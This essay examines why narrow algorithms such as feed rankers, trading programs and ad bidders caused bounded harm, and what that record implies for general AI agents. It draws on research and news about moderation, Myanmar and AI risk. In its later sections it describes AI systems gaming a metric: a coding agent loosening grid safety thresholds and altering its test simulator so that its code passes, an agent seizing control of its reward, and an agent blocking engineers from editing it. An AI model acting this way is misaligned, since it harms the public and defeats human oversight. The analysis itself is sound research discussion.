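Several plaintiffs have sued Meta over scam ads. Rhode Island filed a complaint on 22 October seeking penalties, refunds for consumers and a court-appointed monitor (Stanciuc, 2026, *Rhode Island sues Meta, alleging it profits from scam ads*). The state also alleges that Meta's AI advertising tools sometimes helped scammers, which would go beyond setting bids. In another case, Meta argued in September that its terms of service do not promise "the impossible task" of keeping every user from ever seeing misleading content (MediaPost, 2026, *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit*).

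### What a budget cap limits

A budget caps what an advertiser such as the shoe shop can lose if its bidding program goes wrong, even if nobody understands the fault. Knight Capital had no such cap on its router.

The harm to other people depends on what the money buys. Suppose a scammer has a budget of $1,000 and pays $10 per thousand views, which buys 100,000 views. If one viewer in 10,000 loses $5,000, the ads cost ten people a total of $50,000. In general,

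harm to others ≤ budget × greatest harm that a dollar of ads can do

Each dollar spent on shoe ads does almost no harm, while each dollar spent in this example does $50 of harm. A spending cap doesn't reduce the harm per dollar, and it doesn't reliably limit total spending if a scammer can open more accounts. Rhode Island's complaint alleges that a banned advertiser can return as soon as it has a new email address or phone number.

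Budgets partly protect advertisers from one another. Feng, Lucier and Slivkins (2024), in *Strategic Budget Selection in a Competitive Autobidding World*, studied advertisers who choose their instructions to the bidding programs strategically. When advertisers can set budgets, the guarantee of half the possible value still holds in the simplest kind of equilibrium. When they can set only a value per click or a target return, the loss can grow in proportion to the number of advertisers.

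A budget can also change who sees an ad. When Ali and colleagues ran identical ads with different budgets, the share of men in the audience fell from over 55% at very low budgets to under 45% at high ones. This is probably because other advertisers bid more for women, so a low bidder mostly reaches men.

Separate budgets for different groups can correct this kind of skew. Imana and colleagues found that dividing an advertiser's money between campaigns aimed at different groups reached more people in every group than Meta's correction did, and at lower cost. Corpus and Koenecke (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, tried a similar method with a US state agency whose Google ads for small-business support had gone disproportionately to men. They set aside part of the budget for ads to people whose gender Google could not infer, so that those people would not be excluded, and the skew fell. In these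 cases, budgets limited a harm to other people because someone had measured the harm and divided the money accordingly.

### The same bids under two auction rules

Bidding programs can also harm the websites that sell ad space by learning to keep prices low. Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, simulated two programs that bid against each other a million times for an item worth $1 to each. The programs used Q-learning, as did the simulated traders that learned to act as a cartel. They could choose among 19 bids, from 5 to 95 cents.

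The programs ended up bidding 95 cents in second-price auctions, as competitive bidders would, but the average price in first-price auctions was 24 cents. Nobody had programmed them to cooperate, and they kept no record of earlier auctions apart from their estimates of each bid's value.

Banchio and Skrzypacz tested several explanations, and their simulations best supported one based on the winner's incentives. In a first-price auction, a program that wins with a bid of 80 cents against a rival's 30 cents learns that it would do better to bid 35 cents. It lowers its bid, and the next bid that both programs settle on tends to be low. In a second-price auction, the winner pays 30 cents whether it bids 35 cents or 80 cents, so it has no incentive to lower its bid.

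Telling bidders the lowest bid that would have won also raised the price. Suppose both programs move from 30 cents to 40 cents. Each wins half the time, so its average profit falls from 35 cents to 30 cents, and without this information it tends to go back to 30. With it, each program can work out that a bid of 30 cents would now earn nothing, because the other program bids 40. Bids in first-price auctions rose close to the competitive level when bidders had this information. Google began giving it to bidders when it moved its ad exchange to first-price auctions in 2019.

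The harm to sellers depends on the combination of auction rules and bidding program. Rawat (2023) simulated several kinds of program in *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid*. With simple Q-learning and fixed values, the auction format made almost no difference on average. First-price auctions brought in less money with more sophisticated learning programs, but more with programs that spread a budget over many auctions. Rawat argues that these budget-spreading programs are the closest to what large ad platforms use.

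The programs in Banchio and Skrzypacz's experiment had the same 19 bids under both rules, so the action space can't explain the difference between 24 cents and 95 cents. The worst case for the seller was also the same, since both programs could have bid 5 cents in either auction. The rules changed which bids the programs learned to prefer. Removing every bid below 50 cents would have guaranteed the seller at least 50 cents under either rule.

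## Whether human moderation limited the harm

People who credit the narrow action space sometimes add that the damage stayed bounded "not because anyone moderated" these systems. Whether that is true depends on what counts as moderation. People could have limited the harm in four ways:

- Approving single decisions: someone checks each ranking, order or bid before it takes effect.
- Removing content afterwards: staff or software delete a post or ban an advertiser. The nearest equivalent in finance is cancelling a trade.
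- Changing the metric: engineers alter the number that the system maximizes.
- Choosing the permitted actions: designers or regulators decide what the system can output at all.

People rarely approve these algorithms' decisions one by one, and only some trading firms require it. In 2019 YouTube reported that its homepage alone recommended more than 200 million videos a day, far too many for people to approve individually.

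The claim is doubtful for the other three. Exchanges cancelled thousands of trades after the flash crash, and Meta bans some scam advertisers and charges others more. Recommenders provide the most evidence, because their owners have changed the metrics several times and have moderated much more in some countries and years than in others.

### YouTube's changes of metric

YouTube's recommender once relied heavily on clicks. In a 2021 account of the system's history, YouTube gives the example of a tennis fan looking for footage of a Wimbledon match. The fan clicks on one promising title after another but finds only people talking about the match in their bedrooms. The system counts each click as a success, although the fan wanted none of the videos.

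In 2012 YouTube added watch time to the metric, and views immediately fell by 20%. Watch time was also flawed, because people sometimes stay up late watching videos they later regret. So YouTube began asking viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and it counts only time spent on videos rated four or five as "valued watchtime". Most people don't answer the surveys, so a model predicts the ratings they would have given.

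In 2015 the company also lowered the ranking of sensational tabloid videos, regardless of their predicted engagement. In 2019 it began doing the same to "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its rules, such as those promoting phony cures. Human evaluators rate a sample of videos and software trained on their ratings assesses the rest, so human judgment affects billions of recommendations that no person reviews.

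The 2019 change applied to less than 1% of videos, and people could still find them through search. YouTube says the change led to a 70% drop in US watch time on borderline videos recommended to non-subscribers. Both figures come from the company, and the 70% measures viewing rather than harm. YouTube also says that borderline videos are no more engaging than others on average. Both claims could be true, since a personalized recommender only has to find the few viewers who like such videos.

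More surprisingly, YouTube says that ranking tabloid videos lower raised total watch time by 0.5% over two and a half months. If so, the program had been doing badly on its own metric, probably because it chose videos that added minutes immediately but lost more over the following weeks. The simulations suggested that a short planning horizon can protect users from slow manipulation, but here it seems to have given them more low-quality videos.

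YouTube now says its system aims for long-term value to users. According to the trade publication PPC Land, a YouTube director named Beaupré said this is judged by whether users come back and feel that the platform met their expectations. That is probably a better proxy than clicks, but a program that directly maximized return visits could also raise its score more by changing its users' habits and tastes.

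### Facebook's weights

On 11 January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook's feed would aim for "more meaningful social interactions" instead of relevant content. Fortune (2018) reported that people would probably spend less time on the site as a result. A week later the head of the feed announced that it would also favour news from publications that users rated as trustworthy (Mosseri, 2018, in *News Feed FYI*).

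The *Wall Street Journal* published the weights from internal Facebook documents in 2021. A like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction or a plain reshare 5, and a substantial comment 30. Ten substantial comments counted as much as 300 likes, whether the commenters were congratulating someone or quarrelling. European political parties blamed the change to these weights for pushing them towards negative posts.

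Facebook's staff then revised the weights gradually. According to the *Washington Post*, the company cut the weight of the angry reaction from 5 points to 4 in 2018 and to zero in September 2020. Its data scientists found that people then saw less misinformation and graphic violence, and used Facebook as much as before. In 2020 the company also stopped giving extra weight to health and political posts that it expected to spread through long chains of resharing. According to an internal memo quoted by the *Journal*, Zuckerberg would not extend this change to other subjects if it meant a material loss of "meaningful social interactions".

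People did moderate the metric, but this did not always reduce harm. The 2018 weights seem to have rewarded quarrels for two or three years before staff removed some of the reward. The program only ranked posts throughout, yet the harm apparently rose and fell with the weights. The narrow action space may have limited how bad the harm could get, but it can't explain those changes.

### Temporary measures around the 2020 election

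Facebook prepared emergency measures for the 2020 US election. The *New York Times* reported that, shortly after the vote, the company gave more weight to an internal score for the quality of news publishers, which made mainstream outlets such as CNN and NPR more visible and reduced the visibility of highly partisan pages. In 2024 Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues estimated that views of untrustworthy news fell by about a quarter while the emergency measures were in effect. That period overlapped with the experiment on chronological feeds, so the experiment's ranked feed probably contained less untrustworthy news than usual.

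Facebook had withdrawn many of the measures by 6 January 2021, when rioters stormed the Capitol, and it restored some that day. The company said it had always meant the measures to be temporary.

In a related test, Facebook trained a model to recognize posts that users would call "bad for the world" and moved those posts down the feed. People saw fewer of them but also opened the app less often. According to the *Times*, the company then adopted a weaker version that did not reduce visits.

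One emergency measure restricted what Facebook's software could recommend instead of changing the metric. In October 2020 Zuckerberg told the US Senate that Facebook had stopped recommending political groups. The Markup, a news organization that collects data from volunteers' browsers, found in January 2021 that Facebook was still recommending them. To enforce such a ban, software has to recognize which groups are political, and any group it misses can still be recommended.

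### Meta removes fewer posts

In January 2025 Meta, which owns Facebook, loosened its rules on speech and switched off much of its automatic removal. Human Rights Myanmar's *A year of hate speech and Facebook moderation in Myanmar* (2026) compares Meta's figures from before and after the change. Facebook deleted 11.5 million items for violence and incitement in the second half of 2024 and 1.4 million in the second half of 2025. Deletions for hateful conduct fell from 12.2 million to 2.5 million.

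Meta's figures show no large rise in dangerous posts after these deletions ceased, which suggests that the deletions had not been preventing one. The company told AFP that the prevalence of hateful conduct did not increase during 2025, according to The Star's *Watchdog* (2026). Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* puts violent and graphic content on Facebook at 0.20–0.21% in the second quarter of 2026, up from 0.15–0.16% two quarters earlier, and attributes the rise to world events. Some of the missing deletions would have been errors. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) claims that enforcement mistakes in the United States fell by more than 75%.

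However, these prevalence figures count only posts that break Meta's rules. When a company permits something it used to ban, people can post more of it without raising the figure. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, counted threats and abuse itself and found a fourfold increase, according to Ynet's *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold*. The group's researchers blame both the looser rules and more political content in people's feeds. Since Meta changed what it removed and what it showed at about the same time, the count can't separate the two effects.

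### Facebook in Myanmar

Facebook in Myanmar before 2018 is the closest example of what happens when a recommender has very little moderation. In August 2017 the army began an operation against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, which drove more than 700,000 people into Bangladesh. Amnesty International's *The Social Atrocity* reports that in mid-2014 Facebook had a single Burmese-speaking moderator for the country, based in Dublin. The company has never disclosed how many it had during the killings.

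*Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018), which Facebook commissioned from the consultancy BSR, notes that local organizations had been raising concerns with the company since 2012. By the time of the review, about 20 million people in Myanmar used Facebook, and for most of them it was effectively the whole internet. The company by then had more than 60 staff working on the country, a year after the worst of the violence.

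The main investigations place most of the responsibility on human organizers. A fact-finding mission for the UN Human Rights Council reported in 2018 that the army was the main perpetrator and that the operations showed a level of coordination possible only under a single command. It traced the deliberate targeting of civilians to a counterinsurgency policy from the 1960s. Other UN investigators later examined 10,000 posts made on 43 Facebook pages in the second half of 2017. According to Human Rights Myanmar's summary, they found that coordinated campaigns on these pages dehumanized the Rohingya and encouraged hostility before and during the operation. *Facebook and the Rohingya Crisis* (2022), from the Myanmar Internet Project, reports that local activists had repeatedly told Facebook they were dealing with "organized actors" and not just naive users.

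The same investigations criticize Facebook mainly as a host of hateful posts. The UN mission called it a "useful instrument" for people spreading hate and its response "slow and ineffective". In March 2018, the mission's chair had gone further, speaking of social media's "determining role", as Time reported. In its report later that year, the mission was more cautious and said that the extent to which posts had led to real violence still needed a thorough, independent examination.

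BSR concluded that Facebook did not cause or contribute to the risk of violence through its own actions, but was "directly linked" to it through its users. Under the UN principles on business and human rights, which use these terms, a company that contributes to a harm has to stop contributing, while one that is only linked to it has more discretion. Opinio Juris' *Human rights impact assessment in Myanmar* (2018) objects that BSR's review avoided the difficult questions the UN mission had raised. Facebook accepted BSR's finding that it had not done enough before 2018 to prevent people from using the platform to incite violence (Warofka (2018), *Facebook actions to prevent misuse of its platform in Myanmar*).

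The case against ranking is weaker. The UN mission's assessment of Facebook's role does not mention ranking, and BSR recommended research into how hate speech spread. Amnesty International does blame Facebook's features, which it says actively amplified and recommended divisive content. Global Witness, a campaign group, tested this with a new account. After the account liked one page for admirers of the army, Facebook recommended others, some of which carried violent or misleading posts. But the test took place after the 2021 coup and covered recommended pages rather than the order of posts in a feed. Human Rights Myanmar tried to measure amplification in 2025 and 2026 but gave up because the platforms released too little data.

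BSR also found that most people in Myanmar shared a post by copying its text into a new one. This made removal less effective, because deleting the original left the copies in place. The ranking program could still have contributed to the harm, because it determined how prominently each copy appeared.

Myanmar is at best a rough guide to what happens without adequate human moderation. The army had persecuted minorities for decades before Facebook arrived, and nobody can say how many people would have died if the feed had been chronological. Critics also study Myanmar because a massacre happened there. Amnesty International accuses Meta of neglecting moderation across the Global South, and most of those countries had no comparable massacre. Weak moderation was therefore not enough to produce one, and a fair test would have to compare many weakly moderated countries, including those that had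 no massacre.

Still, after Myanmar, it is hard to argue that a program that only ranks content is safe without moderation. According to the UN's evidence, a platform with such a program and very few moderators was useful to people preparing an atrocity there. Even a slight contribution from the ranking would have been a grave harm.

### Acting only through people

Defenders of the action-space explanation can reasonably reply that even an unmoderated recommender could act only through what people wrote and did. A publisher's notes on a Facebook presentation (Berke (2018), in *Facebook webinar re*) describe the feed's starting point as an inventory of posts from a user's friends and publishers. The program could not invent a rumour about the Rohingya, write to a soldier or burn a village, so people had to write the lies and carry out the killings.

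This reply is right about an important class of harms, because a ranking program can't carry out a plan that no human is willing to carry out, however well the plan would serve the program's metric. But this limit depends on how people respond to the rankings. The same set of permitted rankings might at worst start family quarrels in one country but help an army prepare the public for mass murder in another.

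Moderation also narrows the action space. When a moderator deletes a post, the recommender can no longer choose it, so a moderated recommender has fewer actions available than an unmoderated one, even though both only rank posts. If a narrow action space limits the harm from a well-moderated feed, part of that effect is due to the moderators.

Moderation only partly limits the harm because removal is slow and patchy. Human Rights Myanmar followed 232 hateful posts on Facebook and found that 57% disappeared within a month, before it had reported any of them. After it reported the rest and appealed against the rejections, 36% of the original 232 were still up. Most people who see a post see it soon after publication, so a post has often reached most of its audience before it is deleted.

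### Who made the action space narrow

One objection is that people chose the narrow action space. Engineers decided that the feed would rank posts but not write them, and regulators required maximum order sizes. On this view, narrow action spaces are a form of human restraint, so it is a mistake to contrast the two.

The objection shows that these systems are not evidence that metric maximizers are harmless when left alone, since people decided what the systems could do before switching them on. It does not refute the action-space explanation, however. Unlike an intervention in a running system, a limit set in advance works without anyone having to notice the harm in time. For example, a hard block at Knight Capital's position limit would have stopped its router long before the staff did.

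It is less clear that the people who chose these limits were trying to prevent harm. Facebook's engineers built the feed program to rank posts because that was the product. They gave it no bank account because it had no use for one, so the restriction required no sacrifice. Companies were less willing to limit their programs when doing so reduced engagement. Facebook weakened its "bad for the world" filter when people visited less, and platforms added autoplay and notifications because these kept people watching.

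The containment reading depends on people keeping restrictions even when they are expensive. The feeds provide little evidence of that, because their most important restriction cost nothing. Trading provides more evidence, because price collars and order limits can block a firm's profitable trades, and regulators made those limits compulsory.

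## What the narrow cases can show about general agents

On the irrelevance reading, the fact that rankers, traders and bidders have caused no catastrophe is little reason to expect the same of general agents. Anyone who argues this way needs a rule for when a good record in one case is evidence about another. Otherwise they could dismiss any reassuring example by finding some difference. Katja Grace (2022) proposes such a rule in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* while discussing corporations.

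### Corporations as a test case

Grace sets out what she takes to be the basic argument that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or something comparably bad. Superhuman AI systems will probably pursue goals, and those goals will probably be bad, because it is hard to specify what people want and easy to specify something that is useful only for a while, such as company revenue. Such capable systems with such bad goals would then take control of the future.

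Grace then replaces "AI system" with "corporation" in the argument. Corporations pursue goals, those goals differ from what people want, and a large corporation can do far more than any individual. By the same reasoning, corporations should have taken over the world or be about to. They cause real problems, but few people consider them an existential threat, so she concludes that the argument "proves too much about corporations".

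A defender of the original argument might reply that corporations consist of people who can rein them in, or that corporations are not smart or coherent enough. Grace doesn't reject these replies, but she says the argument must include them if it is to apply to AI and not to corporations.

Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, in effect meet this demand. They argue that a corporation has no clear way to become more powerful than humanity, because it employs a small share of humanity and its staff only partly share its aims and are hard to coordinate. They expect developers, however, to keep building more capable AI until some system could overpower everyone. Their argument therefore depends on a premise about growing capability that is false of corporations, and on the further claim that people won't learn to control AI fast enough.

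Anyone who treats the record of large organizations as evidence about AI should include governments, which are a less comforting comparison than corporations. Governments are more powerful than any corporation, they have built nuclear arsenals, and some have brought disaster on millions of people.

Corporations are an especially useful comparison because their action space is broad. A company can hire, build, lobby, advertise, sue and buy its rivals. If a profit-seeking company counts as a metric maximizer, something other than a narrow action space must have limited the harm it does, perhaps its employees, the law or its limited capability. Narrow action spaces may still have protected people from recommenders, but evidently other things can limit harm too.

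### The premise that has to be added

Suppose someone argues that a capable system maximizing a bad proxy will cause a catastrophe, and a critic brings up advertising auctions. If the reply is that a bidder can only set bids, Grace's rule requires a new premise:

1. The system maximizes a proxy that leaves out things people value.
2. It is capable enough to find harmful ways of raising the proxy.
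3. Its actions are open-ended, so that some sequence of them would be catastrophic.

The third premise makes the argument easier to defend but narrower. The argument no longer applies to a capable system whose worst-case harm is acceptable, so anyone who accepts the premise has conceded the main claim of the containment reading in principle. They can still doubt that people will keep a useful agent that restricted.

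Jenner and Treutlein point to another difference, which is how hard the goal is. They call a system goal-directed if it fairly reliably achieves some objective. A system that achieves something all of humanity currently can't must, almost by definition, find new and strange ways to do it, and they expect many of those ways to involve acquiring resources or manipulating people. A bidder can usually meet a target return with ordinary bids. If this is right, "the objective is very hard" also belongs on the list, and bidders' good record may be due as much to their easy goals as to their few actions.

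### How far the record should move anyone

Bayes' rule gives a way to measure the strength of the evidence. Take two hypotheses. On the first, pursuing a metric is generally mild, and does limited damage whatever actions are available. On the second, only narrowness protects us. Someone who starts with even odds and then makes an observation should assign the mild hypothesis a probability of

P(observation if mild) / [P(observation if mild) + P(observation if only narrowness protects us)]

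The probabilities in this table are illustrative, not estimates from data.

| Observation | Probability if metric pursuit is mild | Probability if only narrowness protects us | Even odds for "mild" become |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded damage from narrow systems | 0.95 | 0.90 | 51% |
| Bounded damage from a capable system with wide actions | 0.90 | 0.30 | 75% |

Both hypotheses predicted the record of narrow systems, so it barely changes the odds between them. The same observation from a system with a wide range of actions is much stronger evidence, because the hypotheses predict different outcomes for such a system.

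More observations of narrow systems add little evidence. Reaching 75% would take about twenty independent observations, each as informative as the first. Billions of ad auctions don't provide these, because the auctions share the same designs, and whatever made the first million harmless probably made the rest harmless too.

Grace's corporations look like the wide-action case, but they are weaker evidence because other factors may have kept them in check. If employees and limited capability would probably have done so anyway, the 0.30 should be much higher. Raising it to 0.80 lowers the result from 75% to 53%. The same adjustment applies to an AI agent that has many actions available but is too weak to use them well.

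People may choose the 0.90 probability of bounded damage after seeing the record. Someone who predicted years ago that recommenders would wreck democracy can't now claim to have expected bounded damage. If that person's theory gave bounded damage a probability of only 0.50, the record of narrow systems should raise the probability of the mild hypothesis to 66%. The evidence is weak only for people whose theory predicted in advance that narrow systems would cause limited harm.

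The result also depends on what "bounded" means. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, distinguish catastrophe from ordinary harm by using two reference points. The *baseline value* is how well things go if nobody deploys the system. The *orthogonal value* is how well they go if events have no connection to what people want, as though the benefits of past and future human effort had disappeared. For a number η between 0 and 1, a result is η-catastrophic if

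value ≤ η × orthogonal value + (1 − η) × baseline value

In the toy example, the baseline value is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0. A result of 7.7 is harmful but not catastrophic, like a robot knocking over a vase, while a result of 3.9 undoes half the benefits.

It is hard to see how ranking posts or setting bids could undo half of what humanity has built. Both hypotheses therefore predict with near certainty that narrow systems won't cause a catastrophe in this sense, so its absence is almost no evidence for one over the other. Evidence about smaller harms would be more informative, but nobody has a credible estimate of the total harm from feeds.

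For the same reason, the record can't show whether narrow actions or short planning horizons limited the harm, since either would have limited it to about the same degree. Separating the two requires changing one while holding the other fixed, which is the aim of experiments that vary the action space.

### When wider options make a bad proxy worse

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives conditions under which a wide range of possible outcomes makes an incomplete proxy dangerous. It describes the world as a list of attributes that people value, such as health or free time, only some of which the proxy includes. The *feasible set* contains every physically possible combination of attributes. Because resources are limited, more of one attribute eventually means less of another. Each attribute also has a floor, the lowest level it can reach.

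Their example is a recommender with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being. The true value is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100, a limit that represents users' limited attention. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are harder, and community well-being is extremely hard. The designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy.

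To see what the floor does, suppose revenue and engagement quality start at 1 each, and diversity and well-being at 7 each. The squares add up to 1 + 1 + 49 + 49 = 100, and the true value is 16. The program raises the proxy as far as it can.

| Floor for diversity and for well-being | Final revenue and engagement quality, each | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 16.0 |
| 5 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
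| 3 | 6.4 | 12.8 | 18.8 |
| 0 | 7.1 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy and the program are the same in every row. The crude proxy leads to the best possible result with a floor of 5, but with a floor of 0 the program does more harm than good, even though the proxy has risen sevenfold.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a general version of this. For any level of true value, however low, a program that fully maximizes the proxy will end up at or below that level if the floor under an attribute the proxy omits is low enough. The theorem requires that states of the world far enough in any direction be either impossible or bad. It holds for every increasing proxy that omits at least one attribute, so choosing better attributes doesn't help unless the proxy includes all of them.

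The model has no separate list of actions, so restricting a system's actions matters in the model only if it keeps the omitted attributes from falling far. This supports the idea that small reach limits harm, but it doesn't establish that ranking has small reach. A feed that helps an army spread hatred can make community well-being fall very far, even though it only orders posts.

The theorem also assumes that the program eventually pushes the proxy as high as it will go. Real recommenders may have stopped far short of that, at a stage where raising the proxy still raises the true value. Weak capability would then explain why they have done limited harm, and a more capable recommender with the same actions could do more damage.

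Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell examine two remedies. One is to hold every omitted attribute at its current level, so that any gain in a suitably designed proxy is a real gain. In the example above, this would make the program harmless but useless, because diversity and well-being already take up 98 of the 100 units of attention.

The other remedy is to replace the proxy at regular intervals with one based on whatever matters most at the time. They prove that this can steadily improve outcomes if the program changes the world slowly compared with the time between updates and sacrifices omitted attributes only when doing so raises the proxy. Without the second assumption, the only guaranteed way to avoid a loss is to switch the program off immediately.

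YouTube's move from clicks to watch time and then to survey ratings resembles this remedy, so the theory gives some support to the view that moderation explains the record. But the remedy works only if people can still change the proxy. A ranking program has no action that could stop an engineer from editing its weights, while a general agent with access to the company's servers might.

### Capability as well as options

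An agent with a wide range of possible actions also needs competence to cause a catastrophe. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) observe in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that most known examples of reward hacking, in which a system raises its score in ways its designers didn't want, have been benign. They argue that catastrophe comes from extraordinary competence, not incompetence. For example, an untrained humanoid robot can move its joints in countless ways, but it will probably fall over.

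The main example is a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. If it acted at random, it would struggle to get a single change accepted. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so a very capable agent scored on the number of outages could loosen the safety thresholds that shut equipment down. It could then alter the simulator that tests its code, so the code would keep passing while the risk of a catastrophic blackout grew. This strategy needs both skill and the ability to edit the simulator. A ranker with the same skill but no way to edit the simulator would have to look for another strategy.

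They also prove a lower limit on how much information about people's preferences an objective must contain if a fully capable agent is to pursue it safely:

bits of information ≥ K / p

K grows with the number of bits needed to pick out one safe outcome. Each outcome has some probability that a capable agent would achieve it if it tried, averaged over the environments the agent might face, and p is the highest of these probabilities. If K is 20 bits and p is one in a million, the objective needs at least 20 million bits. If some outcome is always achievable, p is 1 and the minimum falls to 20 bits. Open-ended settings tend to have a tiny p, because any one detailed future is unlikely to be achievable. A system with a handful of possible outcomes has a much larger p, so the theorem gives little reason to expect disaster from it.

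The theorem assumes that knowing whether one outcome is good gives no information about any other. Marklund and colleagues extend it to groups of similar outcomes, but people and language models can generalize much more broadly. For example, someone who knows that poisoning one city is bad can infer that poisoning another would be bad too.

They also prove that, under mild conditions, limiting an agent's capability by the right amount gives better results than an uninformed policy, which they use to represent having no AI. Their limit keeps the agent's behaviour close to a default and does not remove actions outright. This supports containment in a broad sense but suggests that restricting the action space is only one way to achieve it.

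### An argument that already mentions open-ended actions

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) considers an agent that has to learn its goal from the rewards people send. If its operators send a large reward whenever they like the state of the world, the agent can infer either that the good state of the world is what counts or that the arrival of the reward is. No observation can refute the second explanation, so the agent has an incentive to take control of the reward and then protect that control indefinitely. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* describes the predicted result as competition for energy that leaves people without enough to grow food.

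In a follow-up essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen goes through the paper's six assumptions. In plain terms, they are:

1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about its surroundings at least as well as a human does.
2. It understands the costs and benefits of learning more, and probably acts rationally on that understanding.
3. It has no strong built-in bias against the hypothesis that the reward signal itself is the goal.
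4. It can test that hypothesis against the intended one at little cost.
5. If no theoretical argument rules out an achievement, the achievement is probably possible for an agent with a rich enough action space.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a less capable one in any game it is possible to win, including a contest with people over resources.

Assumption 5 is the premise Grace's rule requires, so Cohen had included open-ended actions without being prompted by the record of ad auctions. That makes it somewhat harder to argue that open-ended actions are an excuse invented afterwards.

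But today's bidders also fall outside the argument for several other reasons. A bidder doesn't form hypotheses about where its conversion figures come from, so assumption 1 fails. Assumption 4 is doubtful for a system with a short horizon, because an experiment takes up a larger share of the period it optimizes over. Cohen also restricts the argument to agents that plan over the long term. A bidder with a much larger action space would still fall outside the argument, which therefore doesn't support attributing the bidders' record to narrow actions in particular.

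Cohen's exception to assumption 3 suggests another possible explanation. An agent that has only ever seen chessboards would probably conclude that rewards come from winning at chess, because the idea of a computer somewhere recording the score would be far more complicated. In this explanation, people are protected by the narrow range of what the agent observes, which can differ from the range of what it does. A trading program may see little except prices and orders. Recommenders see a great deal about people, so this explanation would fit them less well.

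Critics object that a trained agent's goal might be to win the game rather than to get reward. Cohen accepts this for chess but not for an agent that faces one unfamiliar video game after another, because such an agent has to work out what produces reward and then do it. If the critics are right, Cohen and colleagues' argument fails even for agents whose actions are unrestricted.

### What carries over

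Some lessons of the narrow cases don't depend on the action space. In all three settings, at least in simulation, programs have found strategies that nobody intended: recommenders polarized users, traders formed something like a cartel, and bidders learned to keep prices low. These programs could only rank items, place orders or submit bids, so there is little reason to expect fewer surprises from an agent that can also write code and send messages. This is a reason not to be reassured by the record, and it favours the irrelevance reading's conclusion about open-ended agents.

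Anyone who considers the good record of simple systems irrelevant to general agents has to be equally careful about drawing conclusions from those systems' failures. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) discusses some well-known failures. One program, rewarded when fewer dry tomatoes were visible, put a bucket over its head instead of watering them. Another learned to collect keys and ignore the chests they opened. Thorstad argues that many such examples depend on very simple systems, and that none comes close to the degree of misalignment needed for a catastrophe.

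He also asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused for sensible moral reasons. An answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of how an agent would behave after heavy training on a metric. But he is right that the simple cases show that unintended strategies are common without showing that they become catastrophic when a system has more options.

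Harm from general agents may also be detected slowly. Facebook took years to remove the weights that seem to have rewarded quarrels, and researchers still disagree about what feeds do to their users. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second remedy works only if people update the proxy before much harm builds up, and a general agent could change more between updates than a ranker can. This favours the containment reading over reliance on moderation, because a limit set in advance works even if nobody notices the problem. Designers still have to decide where to put the limit, though, and they may be as slow to recognize a dangerous action as a dangerous metric.

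Human adaptation is the most reassuring thing to carry over from the narrow cases to general agents. Grace suggests that "much better ads are soon met by much better immune responses". Suppose a new kind of manipulative ad fools 1,000 people in its first month, and public awareness halves the number every month after that. It will fool about 2,000 people in all. If damage is bounded mainly because people learn to resist, it should also be bounded for some general agents, which favours the hypothesis that metric pursuit is mild.

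Adaptation reduces the harm over time only if people adapt faster than the ads improve. If the ads also became twice as effective each month, they would go on fooling 1,000 people a month indefinitely. People also need to survive the first encounter and recognize what happened, so adaptation doesn't protect against a single irreversible act. And people don't always adapt in helpful ways. Political parties responded to Facebook's ranking by posting more negative material, and traders responded to the flash crash by withdrawing the orders that might have slowed it.

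## Experiments that give metric maximizers more actions

An experimenter could test whether narrow action spaces limited the harm by having the same system maximize the same metric, first with few actions and then with many, and comparing the harm in each case. The closest studies either changed something else too or widened the action space only in a limited sense.

### Finer control over the same cars

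Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) made an early attempt in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They trained programs to maximize nine proxies in four simulators, then scored the programs by the *true reward*, the quantity the designers cared about. The programs never received the true reward during training.

In the traffic simulator, a program controls a few cars among many that drive as people do. Its only output is how hard each of its cars accelerates or brakes. Pan and colleagues varied the action space by rounding this output to the nearest multiple of a step size, while keeping the neural network the same size. If acceleration ranges from −1 to 1, a step of 1 leaves three choices and a step of 0.1 leaves 21.

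Finer steps, which gave the maximizer more actions, left the proxy roughly level but lowered the true reward. The metric, roads and network were unchanged, so this is the nearest thing to a direct test of whether more actions make the outcome worse.

Oddly, the extra actions did harm here without raising the score, whereas the false alert in the video app example did harm because it scored higher than the lesson. The programs with finer control seem to have settled on driving that scored about as well on the proxy but was worse for the people in the cars. This looks more like an accident of training than a better way to exploit the metric.

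The new actions were also all the same kind as the old ones. A program that can accelerate by 0.3 as well as by 0 or 1 has more options, but it could already brake as hard as the simulator allowed. The experiment didn't test what would happen if the program could also close a lane or change the speed limit.

### Larger networks with the same actions

Pan and colleagues also kept the actions fixed and made the networks larger. In one traffic task, the proxy is the average speed of all the cars, while the true reward depends on how long people's journeys take. Small networks learned to merge onto the highway, which slowed the other cars slightly, but larger ones learned to stop on the ramp and never merge.

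To see why stopping scores well, suppose 20 cars are on the highway and one is on the ramp. If the car on the ramp merges, all 21 travel at 50 km/h. If it stops, the other 20 travel at 60 km/h and the average rises to 57 km/h, even though the passenger in the stopped car never arrives.

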